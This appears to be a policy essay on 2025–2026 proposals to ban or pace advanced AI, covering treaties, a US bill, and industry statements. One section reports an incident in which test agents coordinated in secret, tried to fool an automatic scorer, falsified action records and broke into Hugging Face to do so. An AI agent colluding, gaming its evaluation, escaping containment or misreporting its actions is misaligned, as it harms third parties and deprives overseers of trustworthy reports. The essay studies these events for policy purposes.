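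Here the alignment rationale conflicts with people's rights. Officials would interview researchers, track their jobs and punish some of them for publishing ideas. The closest American precedent is the law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. Courts have not settled whether that law is compatible with free speech, because the government dropped a 1979 case over an article about the hydrogen bomb before the Supreme Court could rule.

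The research ban would also be difficult to enforce. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ roughly 5,000 researchers, so governments could keep in touch with many of them. A few people working on an entirely new approach with ordinary computers would be much harder to find. The compute limits depend on this ban, which is harder to enforce than the limits themselves.

### Inspection, force and the way out

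Each country would have 120 days to find its large chip clusters and place them in declared facilities. Inspectors could use cameras and power readings to check what the chips were doing. They could also require network connections that are too slow for training but fast enough to run existing models, because training requires chips to exchange far more data.

A country that suspected a hidden site could request a challenge inspection, with access within 24 hours. But the treaty's Executive Council must approve each one unanimously, and its first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to rely also on their own intelligence services and on whistleblowers, who would receive asylum.

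Violators would first face measures such as sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb data centres, including those of countries that never signed. The threat resembles the "mutual assured AI malfunction" that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed, except that the treaty states in advance what would provoke an attack. Scher and colleagues invoke the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter. That article refers to an armed attack, and training a model probably does not count as one.

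The treaty has no end date, and none of its articles says what would end the ban. The accompanying paper suggests some conditions, which it leaves open to debate:

- Researchers have solved alignment problems successfully for years.
- Experts agree that methods for aligning superintelligence work.
- Strong controls exist against misuse and the spread of dangerous models.
- A globally monitored project can develop AI with due caution.

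This might take decades. Scher and colleagues also expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in very capable systems, which the treaty forbids, so success with weaker models might never convince a cautious government. Amending the treaty requires consensus on the Executive Council, so either country could also keep the ban in place for reasons unrelated to safety. A country may leave after 12 months' notice, but it must first give up its large clusters and chip-making equipment.

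| Question | Answer in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Harm feared | Superintelligence kills everyone |
| Cause | Unsolved alignment, and competition that keeps developers from stopping |
| Protected | All of humanity |
| Restriction and trigger | No training above 10²⁴ FLOP, monitoring of clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, and limits on research |
| End | None in the articles, though the paper suggests proven alignment methods and other safeguards |

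### An off switch for readers with other worries

MIRI also addresses people who do not share its main fear. Six months before the treaty, Barnett and Scher (2025) proposed an "Off Switch" in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development on demand. They write directly to the American national security community and argue that even those who doubt the alignment problem should want the switch, because it would help against terrorism and international instability.

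Barnett and Scher compare four possible futures. They rate the risks of war, lost control and lasting tyranny as high if the US government races to dominate AI. They rate the risks of war, misuse and lost control as low under an internationally agreed halt, and the risk of tyranny as medium. A security official could find this comparison persuasive, though the ratings are the two researchers' judgements.

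*The Closing Window*, which MIRI published in June 2026, asks for less. It asks governments only to make sure they could still restrain AI if they later decided to, and its opening mentions risks to national security before risks to humanity. Barnett recommends that governments track chips, keep chip production in few places, require developers to report capabilities, and talk to China. He argues for acting early because there are no clear points of no return, and a government might not learn that too many chips had spread until it could no longer find them.

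The interests of the two audiences overlap on building the switch. Security officials concerned with rivalry between states and people worried about alignment both want to know where advanced chips are and who is smuggling them. Each group would still want this information if the other's concern were resolved.

People worried about alignment and officials worried about China can both want a way to halt AI development, but they disagree about whom to halt. An official who fears China wants China to stop and the United States to continue. The draft treaty would stop both and let each monitor the other's data centres. It would also presume approval for sales of AI chips between members, including from the United States to China, which American chip controls are meant to restrict.

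MIRI is therefore choosing arguments to suit its readers, but it is open about this. Barnett and Scher say they want the switch because they favour a halt, and Barnett's later paper bases its model of restraint on the draft treaty. The greater risk is that a government could accept the security argument, build a system for tracking chips and use it only to hold back its rivals, which would undermine MIRI's own aim.

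### Does international law already require precaution?

The treaty would create new duties, but Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They treat the precautionary principle as a general principle of international law that applies beyond the environment. Because extinction would be irreversible, they argue, scientific disagreement about its likelihood does not justify delay. They add that the human right to life obliges states to protect people from grave threats, even uncertain ones, which gives states a reason to address failures of alignment and control.

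Their account of the danger separates those two failures.

| | Aligned | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| People in control | AI helps people flourish, and they can direct it | AI sometimes acts against people, but they can correct it |
| People not in control | AI improves human welfare, but nobody can direct it | AI acts against people, and nobody can stop it |

Druzin and colleagues prefer aligned AI that nobody controls to misaligned AI that people can correct, because they see alignment as a failsafe in case control is lost. Someone who holds the control rationale might well prefer the opposite, because people who can correct a harmful system keep their say over the future. The table also does not show who is in control.

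Several courts have treated precaution as a duty. In 2011 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea said that states sponsoring seabed mining must take precautions once there are plausible signs of risk. In 2024 it said that states must apply a precautionary approach to marine pollution from greenhouse gases. EU courts have extended the precautionary principle to health and consumer safety.

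Other authorities that Druzin and colleagues cite leave the legal status of the precautionary principle in dispute. The World Trade Organization's (WTO) Appellate Body observed in 1998 that outside environmental law the principle "still awaits authoritative formulation". A WTO panel found in 2006 that no international court had recognised it as general or customary law. In 2010 the International Court of Justice declined to use it to reverse the burden of proof in a dispute over pulp mills. States can agree to reverse the burden by treaty, as the MIRI draft would, but they cannot rely on the principle alone to do so.

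International law therefore offers more support for the view that states may restrict AI than for the view that they must. In a 2001 case about asbestos, the WTO Appellate Body accepted that a government may rely on a respected minority of scientists when it protects health. A country that restricted imports of risky AI could use this reasoning to defend itself in a trade dispute. If a duty exists, it probably requires states to investigate the risk and cooperate, which is far less than a worldwide halt.

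Under the right to life, people can at least complain to courts and committees, but these bodies have little power over the two countries that matter most. China has never ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and the United States does not accept individual complaints under it.

### Carlsmith's case for brakes and his doubts about using them

Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, takes the alignment problem seriously but is less sure than MIRI that restraint would work in practice. He is a philosopher employed by Anthropic and writes in a personal capacity. His basic argument is that safety work takes time. Some opponents of restraint admit that, in certain realistic scenarios, people will survive only if development slows. In those scenarios, he writes, their position amounts to "our plan is to die". Like Barnett, he wants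 governments to build the ability to slow AI development before they know whether they will need it.

Carlsmith uses an example of two countries to argue that rivals could agree to slow down. Many people assume they never could, because they are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each gains by racing whatever the other does. In the example, the chance of extinction is 50% if the first country builds superintelligence, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes.

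To see what follows, suppose the first country values a future it leads at 1, a future its rival leads at 0.4, a shared future at 0.7 and extinction at 0. Suppose also that each is equally likely to win a race. The first country can then expect these results:

| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 |
| It rushes | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 | (0.50 + 0.16) / 2 = 0.33 |

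The country does best by copying its rival. If the rival reasons the same way, both can hold back without being forced to, as long as each trusts the other to do the same. This situation is called a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all keep to the plan. A government that insists its rival will cheat can therefore bring about the race it predicts.

The result depends on what governments believe about the risk. If the first country put the risk from its own project at 10% instead of 50%, its expected payoff from rushing while its rival held back would be 0.9, and it would rush. Evidence about alignment could therefore matter more to an agreement than new inspection methods.

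Unequal compliance is a danger even among governments that accept the risk. Carlsmith notes that research on algorithms is harder to monitor than chips, so any computing power that escapes a treaty becomes more useful over time. Suppose one country complies fully while another hides 1% of its computing power and secretly makes its algorithms three times as efficient each year. After three years the hidden part can do as much as 27% of the country's computing power could at the start, and after five years it can do more than all of that computing power could. Carlsmith worries that honest countries would lose ground to authoritarian ones.

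He also distinguishes stopping AI development ("red-lighting") from approving further steps once they are safe ("green-lighting"). A treaty that only stops development is simpler to design. But if some development starts to get past it, its members will soon need a way to approve safer systems, and they may find it hard to judge each other's models without sharing secret algorithms.

Shared approval would also tend to concentrate AI development in fewer hands. The MIRI draft already does this to some extent. American and Chinese inspectors would each have to approve any training run above 10²² FLOP in any member country, while most other members would have no vote on the Executive Council. Scher and colleagues reply that without a treaty, perhaps one to ten people could command a superintelligence. That would be far worse, if the superintelligence obeyed them, but it does not follow that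 two governments should hold all the votes. The council could admit more members, though Scher and colleagues want to keep it small so it can act quickly.

Carlsmith concludes that governments should work hard to gain the ability to slow AI down, and that even brief or partial restraint could help. He accepts that a particular scheme might do more harm than good even while a serious risk of misalignment remains, and he opposes giving up technical safety research to campaign for a halt. He is more hopeful about national regulation than about treaties. The rules he has in mind would bar a company from proceeding until a neutral third party had certified that it met clear safety standards, with evidence at least as detailed as regulators now expect for nuclear power or commercial flight.

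## The Sanders–Casar bill and the argument for keeping control of AGI

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. The bill goes much further than the safety certificates Carlsmith has in mind. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Its sponsors argue that people must keep control of AI, and they fear both that it will escape human control and that a few companies will control it.

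### What the bill would do

The pause would cover systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause would start immediately and end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. According to *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (Roll Call, 2026), they would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public.

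Sanders and Casar's summary from early September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes the department's other powers. It would monitor frontier models at every stage and supervise both the removal of dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means losing the legal right to exist.

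The criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones, according to *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in the libertarian magazine Reason. Recklessness normally means knowingly ignoring a serious risk. Since nobody can fully predict a model's abilities before training, a prosecutor could argue that anyone who trained a large model without permission had ignored such a risk.

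The pause ends when administrative conditions are met, even if no one has solved the alignment problem or shown that the next models are safe. A president who disliked AI could prolong the pause by leaving posts in the department empty, and one who favoured the industry could end it by rushing out weak rules.

| | Permanent ban | Temporary pause |
|---|---|---|
| Harm feared | AI destroys humanity or takes power from it | Companies build systems they cannot control |
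| Cause | AI with superhuman abilities, and the companies racing to build it | Development without federal rules |
| Protected | Humanity | The American public |
| Restriction and trigger | No building or deploying superintelligence, or AI with traits that could lead to it | No development of systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations |
| End | None | The department is staffed and has set rules |

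The bill has little chance of passing in the present Congress, which Republicans control. It will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027, and the sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. Some people in the industry support the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind quoted in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). The engineer endorsed it because he thinks the most likely outcome of the present path is an "existential catastrophe for humanity".

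### Testing the definition of superintelligence

Under the bill, as Stan describes it, a system counts as superintelligence if it exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, would remain legal under the bill because it is superhuman at only one task, and that skill does not help it write a contract or overthrow a government.

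A general model is harder to classify. Suppose examiners test one on 100 kinds of intellectual work, including programming, law and medicine. It beats the average adult at 90 of them, the average professional at 60 and the best specialist at 30. The model is superintelligent compared with the average adult or professional, but not compared with the best specialists. The classification also depends on which tasks the examiners choose. If they added 50 tasks at which the model did worse than the average professional, it would beat the average professional at only 60 of 150 tasks, or 40%, and would no longer count as superintelligent by that comparison.

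The part of the definition about destroying or disempowering humanity is even harder to test, because examiners can't safely let a model try. They would have to infer the ability from safer tests of hacking, planning and deception, and a model that was good at deception might hide what it could do.

The sponsors' summary from early September used a broader definition that covered systems that "match or exceed" people across a wide range of tasks, which would have included AGI. According to press reports, the bill itself requires a system to outperform people, so AGI that only matched them would not meet this part of the definition.

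A separate clause on warning signs would almost certainly make AGI illegal anyway. Reason reports that the bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", defined as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, including the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Roll Call reports that the list also includes deceiving people, modifying the system's own functions and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A system that matches people at most intellectual work can probably do AI research, so banning systems that can automate that research in effect bans AGI.

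| Test | AlphaGo | The general model |
|---|---|---|
| Beats people at most tasks | No | Depends on the people and the tasks |
| Could destroy or disempower humanity | No | Examiners can only infer it |
| Has a precursor trait | No | Yes, if it can automate AI research |
| Trained with 10²⁵ operations or more | No | Yes, if it is a recent frontier model |

The clause on warning signs covers dangerous models that the definition misses. A model that only designed viruses, for example, would not beat people at most tasks but could still help someone make a weapon. But the clause also goes further than its sponsors suggest. They said in September that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", and Reason points out that, if so, the bill would outlaw models already in use. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI systems, and it would not pause AlphaGo, but it may pause the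 models most people use.

The sponsors could reply that companies could offer their models again once the department had supervised the removal of the dangerous abilities. Removal would work better for some abilities than for others. A company might remove detailed knowledge of viruses from a model and leave it useful for most work, but it could not easily make a model useless for AI research without also making it worse at the programming and statistics that other customers need.

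A threshold would help, such as a limit on how much a model may speed up AI research. One is needed soon because METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" that would cover only recursive self-improvement and might attract Republicans. According to Reason, the present bill uses that term once and never defines it. A narrower bill would need to define it in a way that distinguishes a model that fixes an engineer's code from one that designs its successor.

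### From a six-month pause to a permanent ban

The demand to halt advanced AI development began as a request for a short pause. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Signatories including Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes the signatories' demand to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" and their call for governments to impose a moratorium if laboratories refused.

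Under the letter's proposal, laboratories and outside experts would use the six months to write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit. No major laboratory paused, and no government intervened.

The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, replaced the fixed period with conditions. Signatories including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another AI pioneer, called for a prohibition on superintelligence until most scientists agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. The target also changed, from the next generation of models to a kind of AI that did not yet exist.

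A scientific result could satisfy the first condition, but the second gives the public a veto even after scientists are satisfied, so it belongs to the control rationale. The statement does not specify how to tell when either condition has been met, including how many scientists make a consensus or whether people in one country could consent to a risk that everyone would share.

In March 2026, a coalition from the left and right published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which kept both conditions and added demands such as off switches for powerful systems. That month, Sanders introduced a bill for a moratorium on building AI data centres. A draft from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes both the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement in its findings. The moratorium also had an exit condition, as it would last until Congress passed a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI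 (U.S. Senate, 2026).

By September the condition had been dropped, and the new bill bans superintelligence with no provision for lifting the ban, though its pause on advanced AI is still temporary. The break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents made a stricter law easier to propose. The press release for the bill, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, quotes OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta promising at various times to stop or pause if their technology outpaced their safeguards, and says none had taken meaningful steps to do so. This is a reason to put restrictions into law instead of relying on promises, but it isn't a reason to make them permanent.

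### Why a permanent ban needs more than the alignment problem

If the only objection to superintelligence is that nobody knows how to align it, the objection no longer applies once somebody does. Unsolved alignment can justify a ban with no fixed end date, like the one in MIRI's draft treaty. Justifying a permanent ban requires another premise, such as that alignment is impossible or that no proof of it could ever be good enough. Either would be hard to show about methods that nobody has invented yet.

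The control rationale provides a better premise. If people should always keep the power to direct or stop AI, a superintelligence that could take this power away is unacceptable whatever its aims. The bill's definition fits this reasoning because it depends only on a system's capabilities. A superintelligence that could disempower humanity would be illegal even if it were benevolent and had no wish to do so, or if people had asked it to run the world for them.

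Humanity could suffer "disempowerment" and still survive in comfort, under a superintelligence that made every important decision. The bill's sponsors would rule this out, though some people might welcome it. In his press release, Sanders calls for a ban on systems that "humanity cannot fully control" and insists that people throughout the world must determine the future.

If people have a right to decide their future, however, a later generation could use that right to choose superintelligence. The 2025 statement allows for this choice, while the bill's permanent ban appears to rule it out. The difference is smaller in practice, because a later Congress could repeal the ban by majority vote with the president's signature. "Permanent" therefore means that the ban would not expire automatically and that ending it would require a new law.

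### Two fears about control

Sanders and Casar announced their bill as a way to stop "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control". The phrase combines the fear that oligarchs will use superintelligence to rule with the fear that nobody will be able to control it. These outcomes are incompatible, because oligarchs can only use a superintelligence to rule if humans can control it.

A person can still hold both fears, because nobody knows which will come true. The 2023 letter expressed both when it asked whether to risk "loss of control of our civilization" and objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders". Company leaders also exercise power by taking the risk, because they would have made the choice for everyone even if a superintelligence destroyed them along with everyone else.

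The evidence for the two fears also differs. Sanders's office cites the OpenAI agents behind the July break-in, which sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The episode is strong evidence that a leading company could not contain its own systems. It supports a pause better than a permanent ban, since companies can improve their containment. The fear that obedient AI would give its owners too much power gets no support from this episode and rests on a more general argument about what people do when nobody can check them.

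Progress on alignment affects the two dangers in opposite ways. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a superintelligence would escape control. Otherwise it obeys its owners, and they use it to dominate everyone else in a quarter of cases. The chance of domination is then 0.6 × 0.25, or 15%. If researchers halve the chance of escape, the results change as follows:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
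| AI escapes control | 40% | 20% |
| AI obeys owners who dominate others | 15% | 20% |
| AI obeys owners who do not | 45% | 60% |

The total danger falls from 55% to 40%, so alignment research is well worth doing. But the danger from the owners grows, and better alignment cannot reduce that danger. Only courts, elections, competition or a ban on the technology could reduce it.

Sanders has also proposed a remedy for concentrated power that would not reduce the danger of AI escaping human control. His June 2026 bill, announced in the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, would give the public a 50% stake in the largest AI companies. If a superintelligence did not obey instructions, public owners could not direct it any better than private ones. The fund might also make restrictions harder to pass. If a halt cut the companies'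 value by 10%, a $7 trillion fund would lose $700 billion, and legislators relying on that money would have a reason to oppose the halt.

A licensing department has the opposite weakness. Competent inspectors could reduce the danger of escape by refusing to approve a model that resisted shutdown. But the bill would also shift much of the power held by a few executives to a few officials, who would read companies' plans in advance and decide which companies could build the most powerful technology in the country. A president could use the department to reward allies, and large companies could afford the approval process more easily than their smaller rivals.

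Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed an earlier bill in 2025 that would have had the Department of Energy test advanced AI, defined by a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, according to Congress Docket. Officials would also have prepared options for managing superintelligence, including "potential nationalization", according to the copy on congress.wiki. Nationalisation would end private ownership, but it would carry the same danger as a single government AGI project.

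Supporters of the department can answer that executives face even fewer checks, since voters cannot dismiss them. This is a fair reply, but its strength depends on how the department works. Congress could divide the department's powers, require it to publish its reasons and let companies and citizens challenge its decisions in court. Congress could also replace the single secretary with a commission whose members serve fixed terms, like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Fixed terms are imperfect protection, though, since President Trump dismissed one of that commission's members in June 2025.

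### What a pause is for, and what it costs

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has asked what a pause would be for. A halt that ends with the same companies building the same systems only postpones the danger. Signatories of the 2023 letter wanted to use a pause to write safety protocols, while Sanders and Casar would use it to set up a regulator. That would be useful, but the department's inspectors would still need reliable ways to examine models, and the pause could end before researchers find them.

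The bill might also hinder that research. Safety researchers learn about deception by studying models that deceive. Read literally, the ban on possessing a system with a warning sign would stop them from keeping such models unless they had an exemption. A pause meant to improve safety should stop companies from training more capable models but let researchers work on existing ones under close supervision.

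Opponents also object that stopping forfeits great benefits. Casar replies that the bill leaves room for "medical breakthroughs". His reply is convincing for specialised systems that predict protein shapes or read scans, but less so for general models that can help scientists at every stage of their work.

The cost of a pause is also very different from the cost of a permanent ban. Suppose advanced AI would lead to treatments that saved a million lives a year. A two-year pause would then cost two million lives. With about eight billion people alive, cutting the chance of extinction by 0.025 percentage points would save the same number on average:

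0.00025 × 8 billion = 2 million

If a permanent ban blocked the treatments for a century, 100 million people would die as a result, and the ban would need to cut the chance of extinction by 1.25 points to offset those deaths, 50 times as much. These figures exclude future generations and assume nobody would find the treatments another way. Someone who thinks the risk of extinction is high could still favour the ban. But an argument that easily justifies a pause may be far too weak to justify a permanent ban.

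### Restricting now or building capacity first

*Radical Optionality* proposes that governments build the capacity to understand and restrict AI now, and decide later whether to use that capacity. They would then avoid giving up AI's benefits because of a danger that may never appear. The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, also thinks the bill moves too fast. Its head, Brendan Steinhauser, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary".

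Miotti (2026) disagrees about the timing, arguing in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that governments should prohibit superintelligence immediately instead of waiting for "another warning shot". A government that waits faces the Collingridge dilemma, and the evidence it is waiting for may come from an accident it cannot undo.

Both sides want a capable regulator, which the bill would create, but they disagree about what AI companies should do while the government builds it. The bill would make the companies wait, whereas *Radical Optionality* would let them continue, leaving the public to bear the risk if the government is slow. If a department took two years to set up while AI improved at twice its earlier rate, it would start with what used to be four years' worth of progress to catch up on.

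This is a good argument for a pause at the most dangerous level, but the bill's threshold of 10²⁵ operations may be too low. That threshold would stop work on many models that are less capable than those already on sale. Congress could instead halt only training runs larger than any so far and let the department adjust the limit as it learned more. This would still give the government time while reducing companies' losses.

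In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) doubt that the speed of AI research is the main worry. They expect AI to transform society, but at a pace set largely by how quickly people and organisations change. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it will lead to superintelligence. They prioritise reforming institutions and strengthening society's resilience, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks.

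Resilience is useful whether or not Congress passes a ban. A hospital with secure computers and good backups is safer from hackers who use AI, from AI that escapes its developer, and from foreign laboratories that American law doesn't cover. Building resilience also doesn't require agreement about when superintelligence will arrive.

Supporters of a ban can reply that resilience depends on being able to recover. A bank can repay customers after a fraud, and a city can restore its electricity supply, but nobody can recover from extinction or easily take back power from a superintelligence. Slow adoption elsewhere may not help much either, because a company can use AI in its own research without waiting for hospitals or schools to adopt it. That research still needs chips, electricity and time for experiments, which may limit how fast it goes. The main factual question between the two sides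 is how soon those limits take effect, and outsiders can answer it only if companies disclose how much of their research AI already does.

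## The 2026 calls to slow frontier AI, where the reasons mix

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, who can see how much of their employers' research AI already does, signed a public statement about where this might lead. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published essays on the subject in September and November. Between the two essays, the White House and six companies signed an Accord on Super Intelligence. The statement and the essays are about pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. The Accord leaves the pace to the companies. Amodei in particular combines reasons of alignment, control and national security, which support the same policy only up to a point.

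### What the employees asked for

The 1,171 signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* warn that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They want the US government to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI research, including technology and rules.

The signatories do not ask anyone to slow down yet. They think industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time", which is close to Barnett's and Carlsmith's position. The request restricts nothing, so it needs no trigger or exit condition. That probably made it easier for people from rival companies to sign. Signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer.

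Their personal comments show how much their reasons differ. Leo Gao of OpenAI describes a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" that people will survive only by coordinating. Dawn Song of Meta points out that AI agents can now find and exploit flaws in real software. Laura Weidinger of Google wants assurances that the technology will serve the public interest, and Christian Ryan of Anthropic mentions "the liberties of the free world".

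These concerns call for different tools. Better safeguards on released models might deal with much of the hacking, but they would do little about a race inside companies. A limit on internal research would address the race without giving the public more say. The signatories can leave open which concerns the tools should address while they are only asking for them, but whoever builds the tools will have to decide.

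### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face the same month. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the incident, drawing on six days that two researchers from the evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent at OpenAI. Platformer reports that METR's findings contributed to a debate about whether lawmakers should move faster on ways to pace AI.

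OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. In each exercise, an agent has to break into a program through a particular flaw and bring back a hidden piece of data as proof. Some exercises were impossible by mistake. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart, but some of those with impossible tasks looked for a way to cheat and found that they could leave one another messages in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents communicated this way, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week.

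Within hours the agents worked out how to produce the flag for any exercise. They wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would read the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, so they spent most of their joint effort trying to fool it. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined in because they thought it would help the group, and some risked failing their own exercise to gather information for the others. About 7% of the records the researchers examined contained falsified actions, all small in scale.

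This is strong evidence of misalignment, because OpenAI wanted its agents to solve the exercises by permitted means and hundreds of them knowingly did something else for days. It also shows a separate failure of control, because a properly sealed test environment would have kept the agents from reaching Hugging Face, even if they were just as willing to cheat. However, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers say better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

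The incident is weaker evidence that AI will seek power or set out to harm people. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and where they gave reasons for falsifying records, they meant to deceive the automatic scorer, not people. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined it. That figure is alarming, but it does not show what a typical agent would do, because agents usually found the board when they were already looking for a way to cheat.

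The investigation also did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse harm in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. An alignment researcher would most want to know these things. There was so much data that the investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable".

### Amodei's argument for slowing down

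In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* described how slowly governments move, comparing political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. By September, Amodei wanted the AI companies to slow down.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for the change. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He thinks this recursive self-improvement could outpace people's ability to understand and control AI. The second is the attack on Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

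That forecast goes well beyond METR's findings. Amodei imagines agents with the misalignment METR observed but greater capabilities, and assumes they would be willing to do much more harm, which METR did not investigate. His argument for precaution does not depend on the forecast being right, though, since even a modest chance of such damage could justify a short delay.

Amodei also explains why he now supports slowing down, although he thought the 2023 pause letter made little sense. The models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out an attack, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from. He believes that if slowing down gave researchers an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities, alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

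This is a good explanation of what a pause is for. But if the hardest alignment problems appear only in more capable models, as Scher and colleagues expect, a company could use the same argument next year to say that it must build those models before it can study them. Amodei does not say how researchers would know when they had enough to work with.

Amodei's other reasons in the essay include bioterrorism, economic disruption and the danger of leaving AI to "authoritarian powers". He also wants time for public deliberation because he thinks society should have a say in how people use AI. He promises that a coordinated slowdown would work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", but concern about alignment is not a reason to protect either.

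### Where his three steps divide

His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order.

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its employees have. The evaluators check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for others.
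2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes agreement difficult.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

| Step | What alignment requires | What national security requires |
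|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders can check how companies train models | The same, with protection for secrets |
| Democratic coordination | Slow down until safety methods are ready | Slow down only while the lead lasts |
| Global coordination | China slows down too | China stays behind |

The alignment and national security rationales support each other at first. An evaluator who finds that a company cannot control its agents helps both people worried about alignment and officials worried about cyberattacks.

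The second step works only for a limited time. Suppose the democracies are eight months ahead of China and halve their pace while China continues at full speed. China gains half a month every month and catches up after 16 months. In that time the democracies make eight months' worth of progress, which gives them eight extra months for safety research. However much the democracies slow down, the extra time equals their original lead as long as China continues at full speed. An eight-month lead would therefore give them less than the year or two Amodei wants.

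Amodei can get more time if China also slows down, willingly or not. If export controls held China to three-quarters of its normal pace, the same lead would last 32 months and yield 16 extra months. This is why the third step in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) is to coordinate with China while "holding the line on export controls".

Alignment and national security conflict at this third step. A worldwide slowdown requires China's agreement, and the controls that would prolong an American slowdown make that agreement harder to get. The Decoder had already criticised Amodei's June essay for framing cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies that uses export controls to wall itself off from autocracies. In November, Amodei praised the White House for setting up an incident hotline with China. He has not said what he would do if Beijing offered to slow down in return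 for chips.

### The White House Accord

The Accord, signed on 29 September, is much less demanding. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and six AI firms signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight and lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia among those at the meeting. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, stressed the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended.

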